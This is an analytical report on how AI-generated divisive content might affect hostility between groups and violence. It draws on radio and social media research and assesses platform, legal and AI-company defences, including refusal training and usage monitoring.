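A conversation could be far more potent than a post, but its small audience cancels much of the advantage. Suppose that a hostile chatbot could cool people's feelings by 9.8 degrees, as much as the simulated Republican warmed them, and that 0.9% of people who see an invitation talk to it, as with the ad that offered a dollar. The average among everyone who sees the invitation is

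0.009 × 9.8 ≈ 0.09 degrees,

which is about a third of the starting case.

For a campaign that never stops, the crucial assumption is whether one week's effect adds to the next. If a share *r* of the cooling survives each week, the people it reaches eventually settle at

2.48 ÷ (1 − *r*) degrees

below where they started. When *r* is 0.1, that is 2.8 degrees, hardly more than after one week. When feelings fade as slowly as the policy opinions did, *r* is about 0.89 and the figure is 23 degrees.

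The figure of 23 degrees is not a forecast, because many partisans already feel too little warmth toward the other side to fall that far. Repetition has also had little effect where researchers have tested it, including in the eight weeks of covert arguments. But none of those experiments exposed people to months of extra hostility, so the estimate is much more reliable for a week than for a year.

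The result overstates how much hostility AI adds, because a campaign could have reached some of these people without it. If human staff could have reached 8% of users and AI raises this to 10%, AI is responsible for a fifth of the 0.25 degrees. If AI multiplies the number of posts by 2.4, as it seems to have done at DC Weekly, but the same people see the same number of them, it adds no hostility. Hostile AI posts may also replace hostile posts by people, whereas the experiment on X added hostile posts to the ones users already saw.

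### Who is inside the average

On a platform with 51 million users, an average cooling of 0.25 degrees means about 5 million people are 2.48 degrees colder and 46 million haven't changed. Even among the 5 million, the number of added posts would vary a lot. In the experiment, the median participant got half as many as the average. If feelings depend on the number of posts, a minority of heavy users could account for much of the cooling.

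If the campaign mostly reaches strong partisans, as the Russian accounts did, the estimate is probably too high. But those 5 million people could instead be most of the users in a few cities, reached in the week after a widely discussed killing, and the average would still be 0.25 degrees.

The calculation also leaves out people who hear a claim secondhand. Some may have heard the story about Zelenskyy's yachts this way, when members of Congress repeated it. That kind of spread depends more on whether someone with a large following wants to believe a post than on how many posts AI can write.

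## Do hostile feelings lead to discrimination and violence?

In experiments, people who grow warmer toward their political opponents often become more willing to befriend them and, in several countries, less willing to discriminate against them. Their support for violence doesn't change. But studies of hate radio, and a newer study of Facebook, found that hostile media led more people to attack or denounce members of another group. Both results can be right, because an attack needs only a few willing people who have some reason to think they will get away with it. Estimates of how much an AI campaign would reduce average warmth are therefore a poor guide to the violence it might cause.

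### What changes when feelings change

Most researchers who study the consequences of dislike reduce it and measure what else changes. *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) reports five experiments with 12,341 Americans. The experiments used several methods, mainly games in which people made exchanges with political opponents, to reduce affective polarization by the equivalent of three decades' growth. Participants' attitudes toward personal contact with opponents improved, but their support for democratic norms did not, and they were no more willing to hold their own party's politicians to account.

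Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, found a similar result when they tested three other methods with 8,385 people. These included correcting false ideas about opponents and reminding people of friends in the other party. Stray and colleagues' long trial of altered feeds also improved feelings without significantly changing support for violence.

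All of these participants were American. The University of Bergen describes an experiment by Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues (2026) with about 18,000 people in nine democracies. Participants named the party whose supporters they liked most and the one whose supporters they liked least. A third then read that the two groups had quite a lot in common and wrote down at least three similarities. Another third read that the groups had very little in common and wrote down differences. The rest did neither.

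Writing about similarities warmed feelings toward the disliked group by 3 to 10 degrees in Britain, Poland, Germany, Sweden, Italy and the United States, though the American change was not quite statistically significant. Across the nine countries, participants who did this exercise were less inclined to avoid the group's members and less likely to approve of discrimination against them. They also became more supportive of some democratic rights, including the disliked party's right to run in elections, unlike the Americans in the earlier experiments. Support for aggression did not change, but it was already so low that it had little room to fall.

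In the United States, none of these other attitudes clearly improved. Berntzen says that using Americans as the model for everyone else can mislead, which seems right. Partisan dislike may do more damage in countries where views about democracy have not yet become fixed along party lines.

Berntzen also calls the causal relationship clear, but the results from individual countries don't support so strong a claim. In Italy, several attitudes got worse after people's feelings had warmed. In France and Brazil, some attitudes improved even though feelings toward the disliked group hardly changed, so the exercise may influence those attitudes directly rather than through warmer feelings. The team also measured only what people said a few minutes later, not behavior such as hiring or making threats.

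Writing about differences failed to make people more hostile, and in several countries they ended up slightly warmer toward the other group. Perhaps they had already heard plenty about the differences, or thinking concretely about the other group made its members seem more human. This attempt to push groups apart was as mild as the chatbot that argued for separateness, which also failed. It did not tell participants that the other group threatened their children.

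These experiments suggest that a campaign that made people feel colder toward another group, on average, would somewhat harm friendships and perhaps fair treatment. They give little reason to expect that the colder feelings themselves would lead to more violence. Nearly all of the experiments reduced hostility, so they are weaker evidence about what happens when it rises.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

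The best-known evidence that media can cause violence comes from the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government and directed the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that Hutu hardliners had founded the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. It also made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

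*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared radio reception in Rwandan villages with the number of people from each village whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. A hill between a village and a transmitter blocks the signal, so villages that were otherwise alike could have quite different reception. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would prove little, because people who already hated Tutsis may have been keener to tune in.

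In Rwanda, villages with one standard deviation more coverage from RTLM, a radio station that called for genocide, had 12% to 13% more participants in the genocide. Reception of a station that didn't call for genocide made no difference, so good reception alone doesn't seem to explain the result. Nationwide, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the 509,000 prosecuted participants, or 10%, to RTLM.

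The effect was much greater on militias than on other civilians. The estimate for militia members and their accomplices is 6,000 who joined because their own village had reception, and 16,000 who joined because neighbouring villages did. That is

(6,000 + 16,000) ÷ 77,000 ≈ 29% of militia violence.

The remaining 29,000 people are only about 7% of the 432,000 prosecuted for less organized violence. Interviews with perpetrators suggest the share is this small because the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face, including in villages that could not receive the station.

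*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) disputes the estimate. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization, argues that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. In the typical village, only a tenth of the area had any signal, and nobody surveyed who tuned in. Danning also tested whether reception helped predict violence in villages left out of the calculation, and found that it didn't.

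The second objection is more serious. A poor measure of listening would normally make a real effect look smaller, and can't easily create a false one. The failure to improve predictions is a bad sign, but it doesn't rule out an effect. Villages differ in so many other ways that a cause explaining a tenth of the participation may add little to a forecast. The 10% is best read as a rough figure that could be much too high.

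Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* tested a different claim, that RTLM set off the genocide. Fewer than one Rwandan in ten owned a radio. Violence began immediately in some regions and two weeks or more later in others, and Straus could not match those dates to any plausible map of the station's range. The international tribunal that convicted the station's founders listed about ten cases in which people or places were attacked just after RTLM named them. Even twenty times as many would be a small part of the killing.

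Straus still concludes that the radio had a marginal but real effect, mainly by coordinating local leaders and showing that the authorities supported the violence. This is fairly close to Yanagizawa-Drott's view, since his own estimate attributes 90% of participation to other causes. They disagree about the size of the effect, but both describe a broadcast that worked through a small number of people with power over others.

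### Nazi radio and older hatreds

German radio allows a neater test because its political message reversed within a few years. From 1929, the democratic government broadcast news slanted in its own favour and kept the Nazis off the air. In January 1933, Hitler became chancellor and took control of the stations. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with stronger and weaker signals before and after the change.

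Where reception was better, the Nazi vote grew more slowly in 1930 and faster in March 1933. It is hard to see how some other difference between places with good and poor reception could explain why the pattern reversed just when the programmes did. Signal strength was also unrelated to crime rates before 1920 and to attacks on Jews in the 1920s.

Adena and colleagues studied what ordinary Germans did to Jews in the later 1930s. Cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger had 21% more deportations, or about 2.5 more people than the average of 11.7. Most of these early deportations followed denunciations by other Germans. Cities with better reception also sent 22% more antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. But the signal had no significant effect on attacks on synagogues in November 1938. The party organized those attacks and largely carried them out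 itself, so it did not need to persuade local listeners.

Among cities that had a Jewish community in the Middle Ages, Adena and colleagues found that the effect of radio differed by whether townspeople had massacred Jews there during the Black Death. In cities where they had, the effect was 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. In cities where they had not, the same increase in signal strength was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters.

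Events in 1349 are a questionable measure of opinion in 1937, but the effects were also stronger where an antisemitic party had more support in the 1924 election. Propaganda seems to have had the most effect where people were already inclined to believe it, and to have backfired where they weren't. The experiments with opposing news on Facebook and television found no backfire, but they used ordinary journalism, and a call to persecute one's neighbours may provoke a stronger reaction.

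### Radio from a former enemy

Hostile material from the other side can also make people more hostile. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (Dellavigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2014) studied Croatian villages near Serbia about a decade after the war between Croats and Serbs. Serbian public radio was nationalistic and meant for Serbs, but many Croats within range listened, mostly to its nonpolitical programmes.

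DellaVigna and colleagues took an ordinary radio to 139 villages to see where it could pick up Serbian stations. Reception was unrelated to a village's distance from the border or its experience of the war. In villages that could hear Serbian radio, extreme nationalist parties got more votes and graffiti insulting Serbs was more common. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect. In their 2012 working paper, they estimate that Serbian radio changed the votes of 3% to 4% of the people exposed to it.

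They also had 80 Croatian students listen to different mixes of broadcasts. Those who heard Serbian stations felt more animosity toward Serbs than those who heard only Croatian ones, especially if they heard the nationalist public stations rather than a more neutral private one. The students' attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians didn't change.

This is the closest thing to a test of showing people the other side at its worst, which the American experiments on opposing news didn't test. Doing so seems to work, at least between groups that were recently at war, but none of these studies measured violence.

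### Facebook and attacks on refugees

*Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021) examined violence in Germany. It compared anti-refugee posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD with about 3,300 crimes against refugees (a figure from the Migration Data Portal). When these posts surged, attacks became more likely in municipalities with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar ones with less.

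Heavy users might live in towns that react more strongly to the news for reasons other than social media. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at major Facebook outages and about 300 local internet disruptions, which cut people off at times unrelated to their feelings about refugees. In the 2019 version, they report that the link between social media and attacks disappeared completely during the outages. The link was also weaker when other big news distracted people, and posts about subjects other than refugees had no such effect on attacks.

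The outages also suggest that the posts acted quickly, by moving people who were already hostile from anger to action. If the posts had worked only by building up hatred over months, a short outage would hardly have mattered, because people would have kept the hatred they already had. But an outage also stops people from arranging an attack online, so this method can't separate the effect of reading the posts from the effect of planning together.

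### Violence without a change of opinion

People can become violent without hating anyone more if they change their minds about what others will do. Suppose 200 men in a town would attack a minority under some conditions. 10 of them would start an attack if they thought the police wouldn't stop them. Another 40 would join once they saw 10 people attacking, and the other 150 would join once they saw 50.

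On an ordinary day, half of the first ten are afraid of arrest. Five men attack, nobody joins them, and it ends there. Then a rumour spreads that the police have orders not to interfere. All ten come out, the 40 follow, and then the 150:

10 + 40 + 150 = 200 attackers instead of 5.

Nobody's opinion of the minority has changed, so a survey of the town's feelings could give the same results the day before the rumour and the day after. Sociologists have used models of this kind since the 1970s. The models also show that a small change can prevent such violence. If only nine of the first ten had turned up, the 40 would have stayed at home.

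In Yanagizawa-Drott's model, from the 2012 version of the Rwandan research, media increase violence partly by helping people coordinate, apart from any persuasive effect. Public broadcasts are well suited to this because each listener knows that the neighbours heard them too. When a government station announces that killers will go unpunished, each listener learns what the government wants and knows that the others have learned it too.

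People's beliefs about what their neighbours approve of can also affect whether they act on hostile feelings. A man who privately despises a minority may keep quiet because he thinks others would be ashamed of him. If he comes to believe that most of them agree with him, he has one less reason to hold back. So faked consensus online could be more dangerous than its effect on feelings suggests.

Coordination alone can't explain why radio reduced denunciations in Germany's less antisemitic cities. A signal that persecution was safe might have had no effect there, but it should not have made denunciations fall. Adena and colleagues conclude that radio must have changed at least some listeners' views, for or against the regime.

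AI's clearest advantage over human persuaders is in private conversation, but that is a poor way to coordinate a crowd, because people don't know what a chatbot has told their neighbours. A flood of similar posts from accounts that look local would come closer to a broadcast, as would one convincing fake that everybody in town sees on the same evening.

### Conditions that media did not create

| | Existing prejudice | Organizers | Triggering event | State backing or impunity | What followed |
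|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 1994 | Decades of ethnic violence and a war with Tutsi-led rebels | Militias down to village level | Assassination of the president | Government encouraged the killing | Genocide |
| Germany, later 1930s | Strongest effects where antisemitism was old | Nazi party and state | None needed for denunciations | Persecution was official policy | Denunciations and deportations |
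| Croatia, 2007 | War between Croats and Serbs until 1995 | None identified | None identified | None identified | Nationalist votes and graffiti |
| Germany, refugees | Hostility around a far-right party's page | None identified | Surges of anti-refugee posts | None; the attacks were crimes | Scattered attacks |

Prejudice existed before the broadcasts or posts in all four cases. The other conditions seem more related to the scale of the violence that followed. People hostile to refugees committed separate crimes without state support, while hundreds of thousands took part in Rwanda, where militias had lists of victims and the government's approval. Four cases can't prove that any one condition is necessary, and researchers tend to study places where violence has already happened rather than hateful broadcasts that led to none.

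Generative AI can't easily supply most of these conditions. It can write a threat in a local dialect, fake a triggering event, or fake a sign that the authorities approve. But it can't protect an attacker from the police, and organizing a militia takes more than online messages. An outsider with a language model would usually depend on existing prejudice and organizers. A government or armed movement that has its own organizers and can promise impunity is much better placed to turn AI-made propaganda into violence, which makes it the more worrying user.

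All this fits the view that most of the harm happens in a few places, such as a town where two armed groups are already waiting for an excuse to fight. But none of the historical evidence involves AI.

### AI pictures and the French riots of October 2026

On October 17, 2026, riots broke out in Paris and other French cities. Pictures soon circulated on X as supposed evidence that an elderly couple had been attacked during the riots. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026), the pictures were AI-generated, and one post had passed 3 million views by October 19. The Paris prosecutor's office said the same day that it had no information to support the story.

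Other fake videos and photographs of the riots followed, and Lee and Summers checked a set of them for the Australian news agency AAP in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*. Some were AI-generated, while others were old pictures unrelated to the riots, which can be passed off as riot images without AI.

There is good evidence that people made and shared AI fakes about the riots and that at least one got many views, but anything beyond that is inference. The pictures showed an attack that supposedly took place during the unrest, so they can't have started it. They could have kept it going or provoked revenge, but showing that would take evidence that people saw them and then acted, such as messages on the phones of those arrested. They may also have made viewers angrier at whichever group was presented as responsible for the riots, but nobody seems to have measured this, and view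 counts can't show it.

It is also unclear whether anyone planned it. A person can post a shocking picture to divide the country, to earn money from views, or because they think it is real. On October 21, President Emmanuel Macron criticized foreign leaders who had blamed the riots on immigration and Islamic extremism, and accused them of amplifying AI-generated images. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Macron didn't identify the images. Such a broad accusation can make people doubt genuine recordings too, and the newsletter warns that recordings of real violence were circulating alongside invented pictures.

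Claims of a direct link between fakes and violence are easier to find than proof. Kumar (2026), in *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes*, blames a fake video for clashes in India that September, but one news article is weak evidence of what caused a riot. In Nigeria, a clash between two communities in Anambra State killed at least five people in early October. Ugwu (2026), in *Police arrest two over fake video to escalate communal clash*, reports that police later arrested two people over a fake video meant to escalate the conflict. The arrests are evidence that police suspected an attempt to inflame the conflict, but they don't establish that the video led to any of the deaths or that AI was used to make it.

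Müller and Schwarz's method could test such claims better. If a fake spreads during unrest and some districts happen to lose their internet connection, researchers can check whether those districts have fewer attacks than the others over the following hours. They would need many such episodes, because a single riot involves too few districts and too many other things that could affect the number of attacks.

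## Which platform and legal defences work?

A campaign usually needs social media to reach people, so platform companies are well placed to limit the harm. Changing how feeds rank posts is the best-tested defence, and in the largest experiment it made Americans slightly less hostile to the other party. Labels on AI-written text barely affect how persuasive it is, though European law now requires some of them. Removing fake accounts, checking identities and ending payments for hateful posts could make a campaign more expensive, but there is much less evidence on whether these measures change how groups feel about each other.

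### Five alternative feeds

Piccardi and colleagues warmed people's feelings toward the other party by moving hostile posts down their feeds on X for a week. Stray and colleagues tested whether changes to ranking also work over months and on several platforms at once. Their browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 participants to an ordinary feed or one of five alternatives. Several of the alternatives promoted bridging content, meaning posts that people on opposing sides value or that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion.

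| Feed | What it did | Change in affective polarization index |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging posts up | Moved up posts and comments that showed curiosity, compassion or reasoning | Not significant |
| Bridging posts up, toxic posts down | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied their side's stereotype | Not significant |
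| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Added news | Added posts from 95 credible news organizations, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |
| All five combined | | −0.027 SD |

The index combines feeling thermometers with questions about having friends in each party. The gap between the two thermometer ratings narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. All five feeds pointed toward less polarization, but the team compared them all with the same control group, so all five would look good if that group happened to become unusually hostile. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* explains that the experiment was too small to rank the feeds, so the two that worked individually aren't clearly better than the others.

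The team planned to test ten main outcomes. If the feeds had no effect, ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would still produce 0.5 false positives on average, so a result that barely passes isn't strong evidence by itself. This result is more credible because Piccardi's and Levy's experiments also reduced hostility by small amounts.

The team found no significant effect on most other outcomes, including empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, and well-being. Even people whose feeds contained extra news didn't know more about the news. Trust in people in general did rise by 1.7 points out of 100.

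Many participants stopped answering the surveys. The first survey had 16,823 responses, the one just before the election had 5,700, and the last one, in January, had 3,739, about 40% of the 9,386 people in the analysis. Dropout was similar across the feeds, so it probably didn't cause the effect, but people who answer all three surveys may react differently from those who don't. The sample also skewed left, with 62% identifying as Democrats or leaning Democratic.

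By the last survey, the altered feeds had been running for roughly three to four months, depending on the feed and platform. Stray and colleagues think this was long enough for people to get used to them. If so, ranking has a large advantage over chatbot conversations, because a platform can leave the new ranking on, while the effects of conversations mostly fade within weeks. A permanent change might also have a larger effect, since it would reach people's phones as well as their desktop computers.

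The altered feeds seem to do platforms little harm. On average, participants with altered feeds spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences (−0.038 SD), mainly with the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The feed that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones increased trust and showed no significant decline in experience, so on this evidence a platform should try it first.

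None of the feeds was tested against people trying to defeat it. Software that looks for insults and outrage can miss a politely written attack. A list of approved news organizations is harder to get around, because a fake outlet such as DC Weekly would have to get onto it. However, partisans will dispute which organizations belong on the list. For the diverse approval feed, GPT-4o-mini guessed what an average Republican and an average Democrat would value, and the team didn't systematically validate its guesses. Votes from real people would be a better guide, unless fake accounts voted too.

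A small improvement for everyone can still outweigh a campaign that reaches few people. The campaign in the earlier estimate reached 10% of users and made the average user 0.25 degrees colder toward the other side. If half of the 1.5 degrees came from warmer feelings toward the other party (an assumed share), a new feed would make the average user 0.75 degrees warmer. But the people whom the campaign reached would still end up colder than they started, by

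2.48 − 0.75 ≈ 1.7 degrees.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

A small number of very active users produce much of the hostile material on social media, so a platform could also limit their share of other people's feeds. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this in the Bluesky experiment mentioned earlier. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or a new feed that gave extreme users less weight.

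The new feed contained 6% to 7% less of what the team calls intergroup, moral and emotional content than the engagement-based feed. It also contained less outrage and toxicity, and people enjoyed Bluesky more with it after the election. But it did not significantly change animosity. The team designed the experiment to detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations, seven times the effect Stray and colleagues found, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement.

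It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from limiting extreme users. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a feed that only showed less from the accounts that engagement-based ranking favours, regardless of what they posted. According to Northwestern University's press release, however, the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If so, some of the fall in toxicity came from filtering toxic posts directly.

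The two accounts also disagree about how the engagement-based feed affected people's sense of what others tolerate, which matters for fake consensus. The press release quotes Brady as saying that people with this feed underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports that they overestimated this, perhaps because they saw so many users objecting. The second version is more likely, since the result surprised the researchers. If so, seeing more toxic posts made toxicity look less acceptable, which is mildly reassuring about swarms that try to make contempt seem normal. But the same feed also made people think, after the election, that their network disliked the other party more.

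Limiting heavy users works best when each person has one account. If an operator spreads the same posts over a thousand accounts, no single account stands out as a heavy user. The defence would therefore work better against real extremists than against a swarm of fake accounts, unless the platform can also find the fakes.

### Removing fake accounts and checking identities

Platforms look for groups of accounts that secretly work together and remove them. This can end a campaign, but how much it achieves depends on how quickly the platform finds the accounts and how quickly the operators replace them. Suppose it takes a platform five days to find a set of fake accounts, and the operators two days to build new ones. The campaign then runs for five days out of every seven and loses

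2 ÷ 7 ≈ 29%

of its output. If the platform found the accounts in one day, the loss would be 67%. If AI let the operators rebuild in half a day while the platform still took five, it would be only 9%. So the total number of accounts that a platform says it has removed reveals little about how much it has protected anyone.

The calculation leaves out the fact that new accounts start without followers, which helps the platform. The Russian accounts of 2016 relied on ordinary users' retweets, and an operator who loses an account also loses the users who retweeted it. However, Twitter identified the Russian accounts only after the election, when most of the posts had already had whatever effect they would have.

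Identity checks make every new account more expensive. But a badge that only looks like verification could make fake accounts more credible. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because it sold a "verified" badge without meaningfully checking who was buying it, according to the Japanese website Remember Who Did What.

Strict identity checks also create risks. A member of a persecuted minority may need to post anonymously, and a database of real names could become a target. A platform could reduce these risks by confirming that each account belongs to a different person without publishing or keeping the name. But no identity check stops a real person who is happy to be known for hating a group, or a politician who repeats made-up claims from fake accounts.

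### Notes written by users

On X and some other platforms, users can attach a correction to a misleading post. X calls these corrections Community Notes and shows one to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This requirement makes it hard for one side to control the notes and may help persuade readers who distrust professional fact-checkers. Stray and colleagues used the same principle in their diverse approval feed.

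Research on the notes has mostly examined whether people understand and share misleading posts, rather than whether they dislike a group. If belief and feelings changed in the same ratio as in the experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories, a note that lowered belief in a false story by 10 points out of 100 would improve feelings toward the group by only about 0.7 points.

Notes also take time, because someone has to write each one and enough people from different sides have to rate it. The post about the elderly couple had 3 million views by the third day of the French riots, so a note added then would have come too late. And a divisive post that uses only true stories may contain no error to correct.

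### Payments for hateful posts

Some people post hateful material because it earns them money. Landymore (2026), in *Meta Caught Paying Nazis to Post on Facebook*, describes an investigation by Australia's ABC News, which found that Facebook had paid neo-Nazi and white supremacist accounts through a programme that people can join only by invitation. One of them belonged to a website that even X had banned. In 2025 the programme paid nearly $3 billion to 16 million accounts, or on average

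$3,000,000,000 ÷ 16,000,000 ≈ $190 each.

We don't know how much the hateful accounts made. An income of $190 a year wouldn't support a writer, but it might attract someone who uses AI to fill dozens of accounts with almost no work.

Ending these payments is one of the easier defences to justify, because the posts can stay up and the platform already chooses whom to invite. Doing so might have discouraged whoever was behind the fabricated concentration camp photographs of 2025, if they were after money. It wouldn't stop a government that funds its own campaign or a committed racist who posts for free. Evidence on whether stopping payments reduces hostility is hard to find.

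### Labels and hidden marks

Many proposals would require people to say when AI made something. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether knowing this makes readers harder to persuade. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

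The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it's unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the effect. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the result isn't explained by people ignoring it. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they meant to share it.

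Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message don't necessarily match how much it changes their minds, and their own experiment measured how much people's views changed.

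None of this directly tests hostility. The team deliberately chose policies on which few people had strong views, and the messages made calm, factual arguments. The label "expert AI model" may even sound like a recommendation. Still, there is no obvious reason to think that learning AI wrote a post would put off a reader who wants to believe the worst about a minority.

Labels could matter more on realistic pictures and videos than on written arguments, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, but a photograph of an attack is evidence only if the attack took place. Viewers of the fake picture of the elderly couple could have learned from a label that it didn't show a real event. A label would do less against a cartoon that mocks a minority, because the cartoon's effect doesn't depend on anyone believing it. Widespread labelling may also lead people to assume that anything without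 a label is real.

Provenance marks are signals in a file, often invisible to people, that software can read to find out where the file came from. A platform could use them to label AI-made images automatically. But a model that someone runs on their own computer may not add any marks, and copying or editing a file can remove them, so a file without a mark may still be AI-made. A mark also shows only that AI was involved, not whether the content is hateful. Most AI-made content is harmless, and people write plenty of hateful content themselves.

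Marks may be more useful for proving that a recording is genuine. A news organization or a camera can attach a signed record of when a picture was taken and any later edits. Whoever attaches the record wants it to survive, so the system doesn't depend on a propagandist's cooperation. During unrest, such records could help people rebut claims that real footage of violence was AI-generated.

### What European law requires

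The European Union's AI Act now requires both visible labels and hidden marks. The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* divides them between two kinds of organization:

- Providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. They must also add machine-readable marks to the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate.
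- Deployers, which use AI systems professionally, must visibly label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters such as politics or public security, unless a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has taken control of it.

Only the duty to add machine-readable marks had a later deadline. Providers whose systems were already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so the requirement is only days old for most existing systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcing.

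The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It bans AI systems meant for making sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. The new bans don't cover divisive content. Under the transparency rules, a company may publish an AI-made attack on a minority if it labels the attack as AI-made, although the attack may still break national hate speech laws.

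The exceptions leave a lot of room for a campaign. A propaganda site with a real editor could publish AI-written articles without labels. The Commission says that the Act doesn't apply to someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and shares it on social media. The law firm William Fry thinks this exception is narrower and wouldn't cover a deepfake of a local politician shared to criticize the politician's decisions, because it could influence public debate. The firm also notes that platforms that only carry other people's AI content don't count as deployers. The guidelines only encourage these platforms to keep any marks on AI content.

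The EU AI Act's transparency rules apply to providers outside the EU if people use the output inside it, but a regulator can't easily fine an anonymous operator in another country. Kovalchuk (2026) argues in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* that the rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't deal with the wider threats to European democracies alone. That seems right, since labels do little to make content less persuasive.

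The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, is more relevant to how far content spreads. The Commission has used it to get Meta to make it easier for people to report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram and to challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Easier reporting helps against illegal hateful posts, but much divisive content is legal.

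The Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Besides the misleading badge, it objected that X's archive of advertisements lacked information and that the company prevented researchers from collecting public data. Both failings make it harder for outsiders to discover a campaign. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposed fixes for the violations, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The United States has announced that it will join the legal effort to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

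Recent enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has had priorities other than hostility between groups. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a review for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, concentrates on children's safety and addictive design. Making feeds less addictive might also make them less hostile, but on X the feeds that reduced polarization also slightly increased the time people spent there.

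A regulator could go further and require platforms to offer or use less divisive ranking. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes another experiment, whose researchers suggest that regulation may be necessary because platforms may resist changes that threaten their business. But a government that can order platforms to promote "constructive" posts could also use that power to make its critics' posts harder to find, which is a large risk to take for an improvement of 0.027 SD. Letting users choose their own ranking avoids this risk, and members of Stray's team are building less divisive feeds that people can choose on Bluesky. However, the people who choose these feeds are probably not the ones a hate campaign relies on.

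## Which defences work in AI models and among audiences?

Platforms deal with divisive content after somebody has made it. AI companies can try to keep their models from writing it, and schools, charities or governments can try to make people harder to turn against each other. Company safeguards probably deter careless operators, but most of these safeguards don't affect people who run a model on their own computer. Many short treatments make audiences less hostile for a few days, but few have lasting effects. AI-written replies to people who post hate have had mixed results.

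### What AI companies can refuse and what they can see

Some of a language model's training text is hateful, so without further training the model can readily imitate a racist pamphlet. In refusal training, the developer gives the model many example requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones and answering the rest. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed list of banned subjects, so it may refuse one request and answer a similar one.

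A model can judge a request only from the conversation. A request for a leaflet that calls a minority vermin is easy to recognise, but the text of a request rarely shows who is asking or where the answer will appear. DC Weekly, the Russian-backed website, mostly used GPT-3 to rewrite ordinary news articles, which many honest editors also want to do. Refusing more often could also block legitimate requests, such as a historian's for a translation of Nazi propaganda or a moderator's for the meaning of a hateful slang word. Because a model that refuses everything would score 100%, a refusal rate is of little use unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests.

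Usage monitoring can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows, such as dozens of linked accounts asking for similar comments on the same evening. The difficulty is that campaigns are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a campaign, and that the company's software flags 95% of those and 0.1% of all others. Among 100 million conversations, it would flag

950 from the campaign and about 100,000 innocent ones,

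so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Investigators therefore need other evidence, such as links between accounts, before they act. The company also can't tell from its own records how many people later read a post on another platform.

An account ban cuts the operator off from the AI service, but it doesn't remove anything the operator has already published. The investigation behind the ban may be more useful than the ban, because the AI company can tell social media platforms which accounts to look at.

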